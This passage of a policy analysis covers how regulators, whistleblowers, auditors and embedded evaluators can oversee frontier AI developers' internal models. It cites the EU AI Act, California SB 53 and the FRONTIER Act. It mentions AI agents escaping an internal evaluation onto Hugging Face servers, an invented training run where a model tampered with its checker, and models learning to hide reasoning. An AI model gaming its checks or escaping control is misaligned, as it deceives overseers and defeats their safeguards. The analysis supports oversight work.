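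The last gap is information asymmetry, which Kwon and Casper argue is worse for internal systems than for released ones. Customers complain about a released model, researchers probe it and competitors study it, but none of them can do this with an internal model. This leads to a circular problem, because an authority must establish that the law covers a system before it can demand information about it. To establish that, the authority needs to know how much computing power went into training the system, what the system can do and how staff use it, which is the information it cannot yet demand.

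The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill, would require developers to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, but the government would first have to know which developers to ask. The bill's main sanction is a ban on deploying a model without complying, and it defines deployment as release outside the company. A company could therefore break the law by running a powerful system internally for years without anyone outside finding out.

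Identifying which companies to question looks manageable. There are few frontier developers, most of them are famous, and New York requires the large ones to register and to renew every two years. An authority also doesn't need to suspect a particular company before asking questions. The Commission's first requests under the AI Act went to more than 30 companies, according to MLex (2026). Identifying individual systems to ask about is much harder, because a register that lists OpenAI doesn't show which models its staff are running.

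Kwon and Casper discuss two ways to make those systems visible. The law could base a company's duties on what a system does, for example whether the company relies on its work or gives it access to sensitive infrastructure. This would cover the right systems, but regulators would depend on the company to describe them honestly. Alternatively, the duties could apply once the company has used a set total amount of computing power to run a model. Regulators could verify that more easily, but the rule might cover harmless systems and miss dangerous ones. The cruder computing threshold seems better for the narrow purpose of telling an authority that a system exists, because reporting a harmless system does little damage.

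### Whether the EU Act covers a model that escapes

In Europe the circular problem has become a legal dispute, because the AI Office's powers over the summer's incidents depend on whether the AI Act applies to models a company is still testing.

The argument against coverage starts with the Act's exclusion of research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market or into service. OpenAI's agents were taking part in an internal evaluation. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers say this exemption puts testing out of the Act's reach. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation", built around the moment when a product enters the market or service. He sees no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply before then.

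Supporters of coverage reply that a company can put a system into service by using it itself, because the Act's definition of "putting into service" includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union". Pistillo (2025) tests the arguments on both sides in the memorandum *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* and concludes that internal deployment arguably triggers the Act. On this reading, the testing exemption ends once the company makes the system available to its staff. A separate exemption for scientific research covers only systems that a company built and uses solely for that purpose. Kwon and Casper add that, under one of the Act's recitals (the explanatory notes before its articles), a model counts as on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service.

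The agent's escape is another argument against applying the testing exemption. MLex notes that the exemption does not cover testing in the real world, and the agent was inside Hugging Face's servers. But the wording seems to refer to tests that a company chooses to run outside the laboratory, and OpenAI did not choose this one. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute argues instead from the law's purpose, telling MLex that nobody can read the Act as creating a "regulatory black hole" for an experimental agent that starts operating outside its controlled environment.

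The Commission itself told Soares that developers' duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of its main training run until its retirement. This is persuasive for a model that the company plans to release to customers, because the duties that come with release also cover its development. It is much less persuasive for a model that the company never intends to sell, such as the research models behind OpenAI's incidents. The argument about own use fits a model that staff use for daily work in Europe better than one being tested on American computers.

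Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators could check whether the companies had kept their commitments under the code of practice, such as reassessing risks after serious incidents. But the code applies only to models that already fall under the Act, so this does not avoid the dispute.

The text alone favours the sceptics for a pure research model in a closed test, and the supporters once staff rely on a model for their work. The Commission has so far avoided taking a side. It told MLex that internal use "might" count as placing a model on the market and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty". He added that the Act needs an update if the exemption is as broad as critics fear.

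The Commission may soon have to take a position on accidents during testing. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them in December or January. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Commission has said publicly only that it has sent requests for information and is assessing the replies. Until it decides how the rules apply, a developer that has an accident during testing can decide for itself that it has nothing to report.

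### Why insiders matter

An employee can often see what an authority does not know to ask about. Evidence from corporate fraud suggests how valuable employees' reports can be. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about 17% of the cases, auditors about 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator that polices such fraud, about 7%. In *Occupational Fraud 2024*, a report from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, tips uncovered 43% of the cases and external audits 3%. About half of the tips came from employees.

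These figures support protecting insiders, but they do not fully apply to AI. Most of the examiners' cases are frauds against an employer, who wants them reported. An accountant who finds forged invoices also knows what they mean, while the OpenAI staff who saw the message board in May did not understand its importance. As Kwon and Casper point out, whistleblowing works only if insiders recognise a problem, realise that it matters to a regulator and accept the risk to their careers. Still, outsiders are even less likely to find a problem in an unreleased model than to find fraud.

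Financial rewards seem to affect whether employees report wrongdoing. Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees exposed 41% of frauds in healthcare but only 14% in other industries. In healthcare, whistleblowers can often claim a share of what the government recovers. SB 53 protects AI whistleblowers but offers them no such reward.

### Who has protection, and for telling whom

SB 53 gives special protection to employees in California whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against them or use a contract to silence them if they have reasonable cause to believe that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken SB 53. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

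Other employees in California have a narrower right. Kodama and Chen explain that an older section of the state's labour code lets any employee report a suspected breach of federal or state law. That includes breaches of SB 53, such as when a developer misleads the public about catastrophic risk or ignores its own published framework. But an engineer outside the risk teams who thinks the framework is too weak has no breach to report, and is not covered by the special protection for warnings about danger.

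New York's law has no equivalent protection for whistleblowers. Illinois's protections begin in January 2027. In Europe, companies that signed the code promised not to retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks. Since August 2026, employees whose contracts fall under EU law have also been able to enforce protection under the Whistleblowing Directive. The AI Office accepts reports through an online tool. A researcher in San Francisco can also use it, but would have to rely mainly on the employer's promise for protection.

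California's rules also limit whom an employee can tell and still be protected. The special protection covers disclosures to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority over the problem. The older law covers disclosures to government and law enforcement agencies, managers, colleagues who can investigate or correct the breach, and public bodies conducting an inquiry. Neither list includes journalists or private evaluators such as METR, although evaluators may be the outsiders best able to understand a technical warning.

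### The dismissals at OpenAI

This limit came up in practice on 9 October 2026, when OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

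The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way Korbak communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared what the company had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The two accounts could both be partly true. A researcher can break a confidentiality rule while raising a genuine safety concern, and a company can enforce its rules more strictly against people who have become inconvenient. Outsiders can't judge which happened here without knowing what the researchers shared, what permission they had, and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches before.

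Even if the researchers' account is entirely right, SB 53 might not have protected them, because METR is not among the recipients the law lists. Their former colleagues have reason to be careful whichever account is true. Until someone establishes how OpenAI distinguishes working with an evaluator from leaking to one, an employee in California with a warning about a model is legally safer taking it to the attorney general than to METR.

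## Outside auditors and evaluators

Employees who report a problem take a personal risk and can describe only what they saw. An outside auditor actively searches for problems, and a well-written law requires the company to open its records. Illinois will require such audits from 2028, and a bill in the US Congress would go further. Both let the developer hire its own auditor, and evidence from other industries suggests that this arrangement tends to undermine audits.

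### Two checks in one bill

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July, would require a compliance audit for developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and taken in more than $50 million. Those that have spent at least $10 billion and taken in more than $5 billion would also need an adequacy assessment from an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body that the Department of Commerce licenses. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed the introduced version as the latest text.

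The federal bill's yearly compliance audit works much like the Illinois one. In Illinois the developer must give auditors access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published, but WSGR Data Advisor notes that the developer may impose security and confidentiality protocols. The federal bill gives examples, such as making auditors read documents on the developer's premises and restricting what they copy or write down. The lead auditor must sign the report, which also describes the methods and any conflicts of interest.

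The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. Because the developer makes the redactions itself, it matters whether officials see the full version, and the bill is unclear on this. One clause gives officials the redacted report, and the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes it the same way. Another clause requires a developer that redacts a publication to send the Commerce Department an unredacted copy.

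The outsider has more to do in the adequacy assessment. To get a licence, an IVO must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan of the tests, measures and methods it would use. The developer chooses a licensed IVO, which then judges whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are adequate, including for models that only staff use. The IVO can ask for unredacted records, systems and interviews, and it must disclose in its report any important limit on what it could see.

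The IVO sends a report to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months. The company has 14 days to say in writing what it will do about any recommended fixes. The IVO then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether the company's response is enough. If the IVO later learns something that overturns its earlier finding, it has seven days to report it. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who could issue an emergency order.

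Unlike a compliance auditor, an IVO could object if a company set its biological-weapons threshold so high that no model would ever reach it. The IVO would call the threshold a material weakness and recommend a lower one. It could not order the company to adopt the lower threshold, although the Commerce Department could write rules that make some corrective actions mandatory.

The weakest part of this scheme is the standard the IVO has to apply. Under the bill, mitigation is adequate if it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A company that expects its model to cure several diseases could therefore justify considerable catastrophic risk, and the company is also the main source of forecasts about the cures. Two honest IVOs could easily reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

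Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the bill for licensing verifiers instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. Any test named in a 2026 statute would soon be out of date, which is a good reason to leave the choice of tests open but a weaker reason to leave open how much risk is acceptable. Without specifying any tests, Congress could say, for example, that expected profits do not count as a benefit.

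### Four levels of assurance

Neither the bill nor the Illinois law states how confident an auditor must be before signing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale of four AI Assurance Levels. An audit moves up the scale as the auditor relies less on the company's unverified claims. The paper is the founding document of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), launched in January 2026 by Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI.

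At Level 1, a small team spends a few weeks to a few months on one AI system. It can query several versions of the model, read the model's written reasoning, switch off some safety filters and interview key staff. After three weeks, it might report that it had found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. The team would miss a gap between the company's documents and what its staff do, and would not know about a model the company had not mentioned.

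A Level 2 audit takes months and covers the company as well as the model. Auditors read records of decisions, samples of training logs and accounts of how the company used its computing power. They rerun some of the company's tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers get. This should catch carelessness and cherry-picked results, but only if the samples are typical and nobody is deliberately deceiving the auditors.

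A Level 3 audit does without most of that trust. The auditors stay for years, can examine any system or decision, and monitor training and use as they happen, so they should be able to detect a large secret training run. A Level 4 audit is meant to work even if the company is actively cheating. It relies on tamper-evident logs, checks on the chips themselves, unannounced inspections and several independently selected teams. Brundage and colleagues had in mind uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China.

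They recommend Level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January they thought that Level 2 would be feasible by mid-2026 and that Levels 3 and 4 might be possible in 2027 if serious investment began soon.

In the invented training run described earlier, a model tampered with its checker in 6% of samples and later in only 0.1%. What an audit found would depend on its level. A Level 1 team testing the finished model would see only the reassuring 0.1% rate. A Level 2 team might find the 6% rate if the logs it sampled happened to include the right week. A Level 3 team would be watching when the rate jumped.

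Even a Level 4 compliance audit, though, would not test whether the framework itself was any good.

### AVERI's pilot with Google

Even a Level 1 test can expose one side's secrets to the other. If evaluators send their questions through the company's ordinary interface, the company can see them and could train later models on them. If the company instead hands over the model's weights, it risks losing its most valuable property. In the summer of 2026, AVERI and Google tried a way to avoid both risks with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's small, cheap models.

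They ran the test inside an enclave, a sealed part of a computer designed to keep even the machine's owner from reading its contents. As Mint Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) explains, both sides first approved the code that would run, and the hardware produced evidence that the enclave was running that code. The weights and questions then entered the enclave encrypted. Only AVERI could decrypt the answers, and it graded them. The questions came from an unused reserve set belonging to MLCommons, an industry group that publishes AI benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran the test a second time with its own questions.

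Neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google could not see the questions or the responses, according to *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* by OpenMined, which makes the software that coordinated the runs. An earlier trial in 2024 used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of public data, so the pilot was the first time both sides had real secrets to protect. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Google DeepMind's account of the pilot, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) expect the method to matter most for sensitive tests, such as those on cybersecurity.

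The protection was incomplete. Google kept some of its code hidden from AVERI, which accepted this, and Google's own services signed the evidence that the enclave was sound. AVERI therefore still had to trust Google on the most important point, whether the enclave was sound. The model also fit on a single chip, while the largest models need many.

AVERI gave its findings to Google in a confidential report, and neither organisation published a safety score. That is reasonable for a pilot meant to test the method, but the public learned nothing about whether Gemini is safe. Enclaves also cover only the models a company puts into them. They would not have revealed OpenAI's message board, which an auditor would have had to find by reading logs or talking to staff.

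### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to find few problems. Without lying, the auditor can test fewer things, accept a weak explanation or decide that a deviation was not "material". Brundage cites financial auditing as a warning of what happens when a profession gradually comes to depend on money from the companies it audits.

The best experimental evidence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain polluting plants had to hire an auditor every year to measure their emissions and report them to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment, run with the regulator, on 473 of these plants. About half, chosen at random, were moved to a different audit system for two years, while the rest went on choosing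 and paying their own auditors.

Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so plants no longer chose their own. Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool. Soon after the audits, other technicians repeated the measurements at a random selection of plants, in what the researchers called back-checks. In the second year, auditors' pay depended partly on their accuracy.

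The old system was nearly useless. Auditors reported many readings just below the legal limit. They recorded about 7% of plants as exceeding the particulate limit, but back-checks found that 59% did. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and became more honest only under the new one, which suggests that the problem was the incentives more than the people.

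The plants also reduced their pollution, by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the cuts coming from the worst polluters. The regulator reading the audit reports could shut a plant down, and honest audits would probably have achieved less if nobody had been able to act on them.

There are two reasons for caution in applying this to AI. First, the trial tested all the changes together, so we can't tell how much random assignment would achieve without central payment or back-checks. Second, a technician can remeasure a chimney's emissions within days, but two competent people may honestly disagree about whether a safety framework is adequate. Still, much of an AI audit is closer to measuring a chimney's emissions. A second auditor could rerun a test for dangerous capabilities, or check whether an executive signed a decision before or after the release it was supposed to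 authorise.

None of the AI proposals combines all three features.

| | Someone other than the developer assigns the auditor | Money comes from a central pool | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | No | No | No |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | No, but neither side may have a financial interest in the other | No; the developer pays, but not according to the result | No |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO | No; the developer chooses among licensed bodies | No; the IVO must disclose its funding | Yes, when the government asks for one, but not at random |
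| Brundage and colleagues | At Level 4; below that, standard terms to stop companies shopping for a lenient auditor | From Level 3, the money must come from someone other than the developer | A body that checks the auditors |
| Voluntary embedded evaluators | No | No settled system | No, though a company may invite several evaluators |

The IVO scheme comes closest to having back-checks, because the Commerce Department could order a new assessment to reproduce or validate an earlier finding. Choosing some of the findings at random would cost little, and an IVO would then know, as the auditors in Gujarat did, that any of its reports might be checked.

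Under the bill, an IVO loses its licence if a model it verified turns out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless the IVO had identified the weakness and the developer failed to fix it. But the bill protects IVOs from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except where wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. There is a case for this protection, since few firms would take on the work if one missed flaw could bring claims for billions of dollars. Still, it means a careless IVO risks little beyond its licence, and the bill sets no fine for an IVO that knowingly misreports.

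Brundage has suggested a rule under which "auditees can pay but not select". Adding it to the FRONTIER Act would take only a small amendment, because the government would already have a list of licensed IVOs and could assign them and bill developers. The IVOs would not be completely independent, but developers would lose the power to replace a strict IVO with a friendlier one, which seems the most dangerous part of the current draft.

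Nonprofit evaluators have a milder version of the same problem. AVERI refuses cash from frontier companies and their executives but accepts free use of models from six technology companies, including Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. METR accepted something similar for its work on the Hugging Face attack. Free model use is less corrupting than a fee because it doesn't cover salaries, but an evaluator that depends on it still has a reason to avoid upsetting the companies that provide it.

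### Boeing's delegated certification

The American government went further in aviation, where the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises employees of manufacturers such as Boeing to certify many parts of their own company's aircraft on its behalf. Boeing's engineers did much of this work on the 737 MAX, including work on MCAS, software that could push the plane's nose down when triggered by a single sensor.

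During development, Boeing made MCAS, the flight-control software on its 737 MAX, considerably more powerful, and important FAA officials did not know. Crashes of the aircraft in October 2018 and March 2019 killed 346 people. The House Transportation Committee's 2020 report describes several occasions when Boeing employees acting for the FAA did not pass safety concerns on to the agency. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey that the committee obtained, 39% of respondents in these roles reported "undue pressure".

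Delegation failed in two ways. The people doing the checking answered to Boeing's managers, and the FAA lost track of a system that Boeing changed after the agency first reviewed it. The second failure is especially relevant to AI, because models change far more often than aircraft do. The FRONTIER Act's seven-day rule for overturned findings helps only if the developer tells the IVO about a change or the IVO monitors closely enough to notice it.

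The comparison is less useful for the first failure. An IVO's staff do not work for the developer, so a manager at the developer can't block their promotion. The pressure comes through the contract instead, and it affects the IVO's owners more than its engineers.

In other respects AI is the harder case. The FAA could draw on decades of accident investigations and detailed engineering standards, and it knew how to certify an aircraft without Boeing's help. After the second crash it could ground the 737 MAX for 20 months and take back work it had delegated. A new office in the Commerce Department would be delegating work it had never done, so it would have trouble recognising a poor assessment and even more trouble replacing one. Delegation is safer when the regulator keeps enough experts to do some of the work itself.

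### Evaluators inside the company

Annual audits and pre-release tests both come late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that no test of a finished model could have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deception, adds that much of the danger depends on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. An evaluator who sees only the model can't examine those procedures.

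Apollo has some evidence that the stage of training matters. According to Mint Research, Apollo examined snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. In one scenario about breaking a promise, a late snapshot sided with the automatic grader against the developer's wishes 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier one. Testing only the later snapshot would have shown the high rate but not the increase.

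Apollo therefore wants outsiders to see intermediate models, the training data, and a record of how the developer responded to warning signs. The record matters because individually sensible corrections can be harmful in combination. For example, if staff repeatedly respond to alarming reasoning by training the model on nicer-looking reasoning, they may teach it to hide what it is doing.

In September 2026 the leading companies promised much of this access. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators with access comparable to an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman made the same pledge on 12 September. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence also agreed to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

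More than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators to keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. Frontier companies should not own or govern evaluators, or do other significant business with them, and no payment should depend on what evaluators find. The signatories also want each company to admit several evaluator organisations and let them say publicly where they disagree.

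Anthropic acted first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Six METR staff have company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and with the consulting firm Accenture.

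The Accenture arrangement fits the forum's conditions less well. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. But Accenture earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, and since December 2025 it has also partnered with Anthropic to bring Claude to large companies. That looks like the "other significant commercial business" the forum wanted to rule out, and a critical report on Claude could hurt Accenture's sales.

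OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo. It described the agreements as a first phase. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of partners but concludes that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's stronger promise. No law requires employee-level access, so nobody can hold the company to that promise.

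METR will publish the results of its risk assessments of Anthropic, but EconoTimes reports that Anthropic kept the right to require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Some redaction is unavoidable, since a report might otherwise explain how to get around a safeguard. But a company can also call a finding sensitive because it is embarrassing.

METR guards against this by stating, as it did about the Hugging Face investigation, that the redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the text notes. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, includes a similar statement. If METR felt unable to make this statement, readers would know from its absence that something was wrong, without learning what was redacted. This works only if METR is willing to embarrass a company that can end its access.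 An auditor under the Illinois law is in a stronger position in this respect, because the company has to let some auditor in.

Auditors also need more than access. Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter too, according to EconoTimes. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes the same point in its title. Auditors could spend a year in a company's office and learn little if they don't know which of its thousands of training runs to examine.

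### Cost, secrets and a shortage of auditors

Audit fees would probably be small compared with what the largest developers spend on AI. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that a Level 1 audit would cost between $300,000 and $600,000, a Level 2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. A company in the FRONTIER Act's top tier has spent at least $10 billion on AI in three years, so audits costing $5 million a year would add at most about 0.15% to its spending. The demand on its engineers' time is probably a bigger burden, especially just before a release. Apollo argues that evaluators can study a training run while it is going on, so the company need not delay the release for them.

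The security objection is more serious, because every auditor with access to weights or training methods is another person a spy could bribe or hack. An auditor who works for several developers could also carry one company's secrets to another. Financial auditors and corporate buyers handle valuable secrets under strict rules, and AI auditors could likewise work on company premises and machines. Enclaves would help with some tests. The Google pilot suggests they add less than 5% to the computing cost, although the lawyers and code reviewers needed much more time.

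If these precautions bar an auditor from taking notes, the auditor will find it hard to write a report that anyone else can check. The FRONTIER Act handles this problem better for IVOs than for compliance auditors. It requires a developer's restrictions on an IVO to be reasonable and "narrowly tailored" to protecting trade secrets and confidential business information, but sets no such limit on restrictions for compliance auditors.

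Too few people can do this work now. METR has staff inside Anthropic, an agreement with OpenAI, and risk assessments running across several developers, so one small organisation is becoming the main outside check on much of the industry. Illinois has given the market until 2028 to grow. The FRONTIER Act would let an IVO subcontract specialised work. The Act's assessment duty would begin a year after the government licensed the first IVO with capacity to take a client, and would never begin if no IVO qualified.

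Large firms such as Accenture could quickly supply more auditors, but a fast-growing profession may turn audits into checklists that junior staff can complete. Brundage and colleagues propose accreditation, and a body to audit the auditors, to prevent this. Both would also need experts from the same small pool.

Supporters of the FRONTIER Act see competition between verifiers as a strength. Fathom, a group that campaigns for independent verification, argues that a competitive market would improve verifiers' methods faster than any law could, provided the verifiers were accountable for real-world outcomes. All IVOs would have to meet one public standard, and those that approved unsafe models could lose their licences.

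This depends on bad verification coming to light quickly, which may not happen in AI. A model with poor safeguards can run for years without causing a catastrophe, and in the meantime the lenient IVO gains clients. Gujarat's auditors also competed for clients, and under the old system the plants were paying for a reading just below the limit. Competition would be much safer if the government assigned the work and used random back-checks to decide who got more of it.

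## What a regulator can inspect for itself

A regulator with investigative powers isn't paid by the developer and can choose what to examine. The EU AI Office has these powers, unlike the American state offices.

The AI Office prefers to start with informal talks about how a company assesses and reduces risks. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes these "technical compliance dialogues" as the office's "first tool of choice". The formal powers are for cases where talks are not enough. The office will therefore learn much of what it knows informally, from companies that know it could compel them to answer.

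### Demanding documents

Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission demand the documentation a provider already has to keep, along with any other information it needs to judge whether the provider complies. Lawfare says these materials include technical documentation, summaries of training data and model reports. The European Commission's text of *Article 91* requires each request to state its purpose, specify the information and set a deadline.

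A company can gain time by not answering the Commission's first request. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission can then send a second, and a company that ignores that one risks a fine. Lying is riskier because, as Cornelißen notes, fines also cover incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A company that wants to withhold information is safest answering exactly what the Commission asked and no more.

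Suppose the AI Office asked for the final deception test in the invented training run, where tampering fell from 6% of samples to 0.1%. The company could answer in full by sending only the 0.1% figure. To find the 6%, the office would have to ask for test results from every stage of training, or for a list of the changes engineers made to the checker. It could also ask for everything, but its staff would then have to read it all.

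### Testing the model

Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. The office can do this if the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, the Act's term for the large-scale dangers of the most advanced models. It must first consult the AI Board, which is made up of representatives of the member states. A "qualified alert" from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts that advises the office, can prompt an evaluation.

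The provider must give access through an API (the interface that customers' software uses) or other technical means, and hand over source code if the office asks. The law firm CMS found that a draft of the detailed rules also mentioned model weights and the computers that host the model. The final rules took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

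What testers can examine depends on the kind of access they have. Testers using an ordinary API see only the finished model with its safeguards on. If they had the weights, they could remove the safeguards, but the office would then have to keep the weights secure. The European Commission has to specify the technical means, components and conditions of access, which leaves a company's engineers and lawyers with many details to discuss before any test begins.

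A dispute over Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at hacking, suggests how long such discussions can take. In May 2026, before the office had its powers, its director told the European Parliament that talks with Anthropic had not led to access, according to LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. OpenAI offered the Commission its own latest model the same month. A Commission spokesman said the office would make sure it got access to Mythos, if needed, once its powers began in August.

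Anthropic then offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, but the two sides still had to agree on secure arrangements, according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. By 10 September ENISA was testing Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Cornelißen reports. Getting from the parliamentary hearing to a test took about four months, in an industry that releases new models every few months.

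Anthropic made its offer before August, so the AI Office did not force the offer, although the company knew that the powers were coming. It was also reasonable to negotiate over security, since anyone who broke into ENISA might get hold of a model that finds security flaws. But a company that only wanted to delay could make the same argument, and the AI Office would have trouble telling the difference. The AI Office could reduce this problem by agreeing on secure testing arrangements with each developer before it needs them. The Commission has promised a blueprint for structured access, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*.

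### Requiring changes

Under Article 93, the Commission can tell a provider to meet its obligations, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can require a provider to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation under Article 92 has raised serious and substantiated concern, so a provider that delays access to its model also delays any order to reduce that risk.

Article 93 allows the AI Office to hold a structured dialogue with the provider before requiring anything of it. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Lawfare compares this to EU competition law, in which companies often settle a case by promising to change their behaviour.

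Binding commitments take less time than a contested order, and the company may know better than the regulator how to fix its own system. But the company can also tell more easily than the regulator which promises would require little of it. It could offer a monitoring system it had already decided to build, or a test it knows the model will pass. Officials who have evaluated the model themselves are much harder to satisfy with such offers, which is a good reason to test the model before negotiating.

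If the Commission is considering a fine, the rules that took effect in August also give the company the right to see the case file and reply in writing to preliminary findings. These ordinary rights of defence will add months to any serious case.

### The first requests, August to December 2026

Press reports give several dates for the letters in which the AI Office first used its powers. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers, dates them to 24 August. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, told Euractiv about them two days later, and the Commission confirmed them on 1 September, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

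Reports also differ on which companies received which questions. Several mention safety questions and "more than 30" companies together, as if all had received the same letter. According to Virkkunen, more than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules, while some developers of the most advanced models received questions about security. That fits Mätzler's report that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions, and a Commission spokesman's statement that there were two strands.

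| Date | Recipients | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 24 August | More than 30 companies | Copyright and transparency |
| 24 August | Some developers of the most advanced models, number not published | Protection against theft of the model, outside evaluators' access, monitoring after release |
| By 9 October | OpenAI and Anthropic | The attacks by their AI agents |

The Commission did not name the recipients, but *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that they were in the United States, Europe and Asia. Virkkunen wanted to know how developers stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model. The office also asked what developers do with safety recommendations from outsiders. Some of the copyright letters went to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions.

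OpenAI and Anthropic may not have received a letter in August. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the office had left out some providers because it was already in close dialogue with them, and Cornelißen relays a report that the letters went mainly to firms without such contact. The Commission would not say whether the two companies were among the recipients. *KI-Angriffe* (dpa-AFX, 2026) reports that the Commission sent both companies requests in October.

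By late November the Commission was asking the two companies how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed in response, according to a report summarised by Uuk. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. That may be the most useful of the four questions, because it concerns future incidents as well as past ones.

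Stanciuc reports that both companies had replied by early December, but the Commission has not published the replies. If it opens formal proceedings by January, it will have moved about as quickly as it did under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. According to Lawfare, the Commission opened proceedings against X within months of that law's rules taking effect. None of its early cases under that law led to a fine in the first year.

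### How many people do the work

Published figures for the AI Office's staff range from 36 to more than 140, mostly because they count different things. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. The Next Web counted 36 in the unit that evaluates the most advanced models.

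*Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reported at the end of July that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. If they all joined the safety unit, it would have nearly doubled. But 36, 38 and "over 40" are close enough that the reporters may have been counting the same team. Virkkunen's figure is the safest to use.

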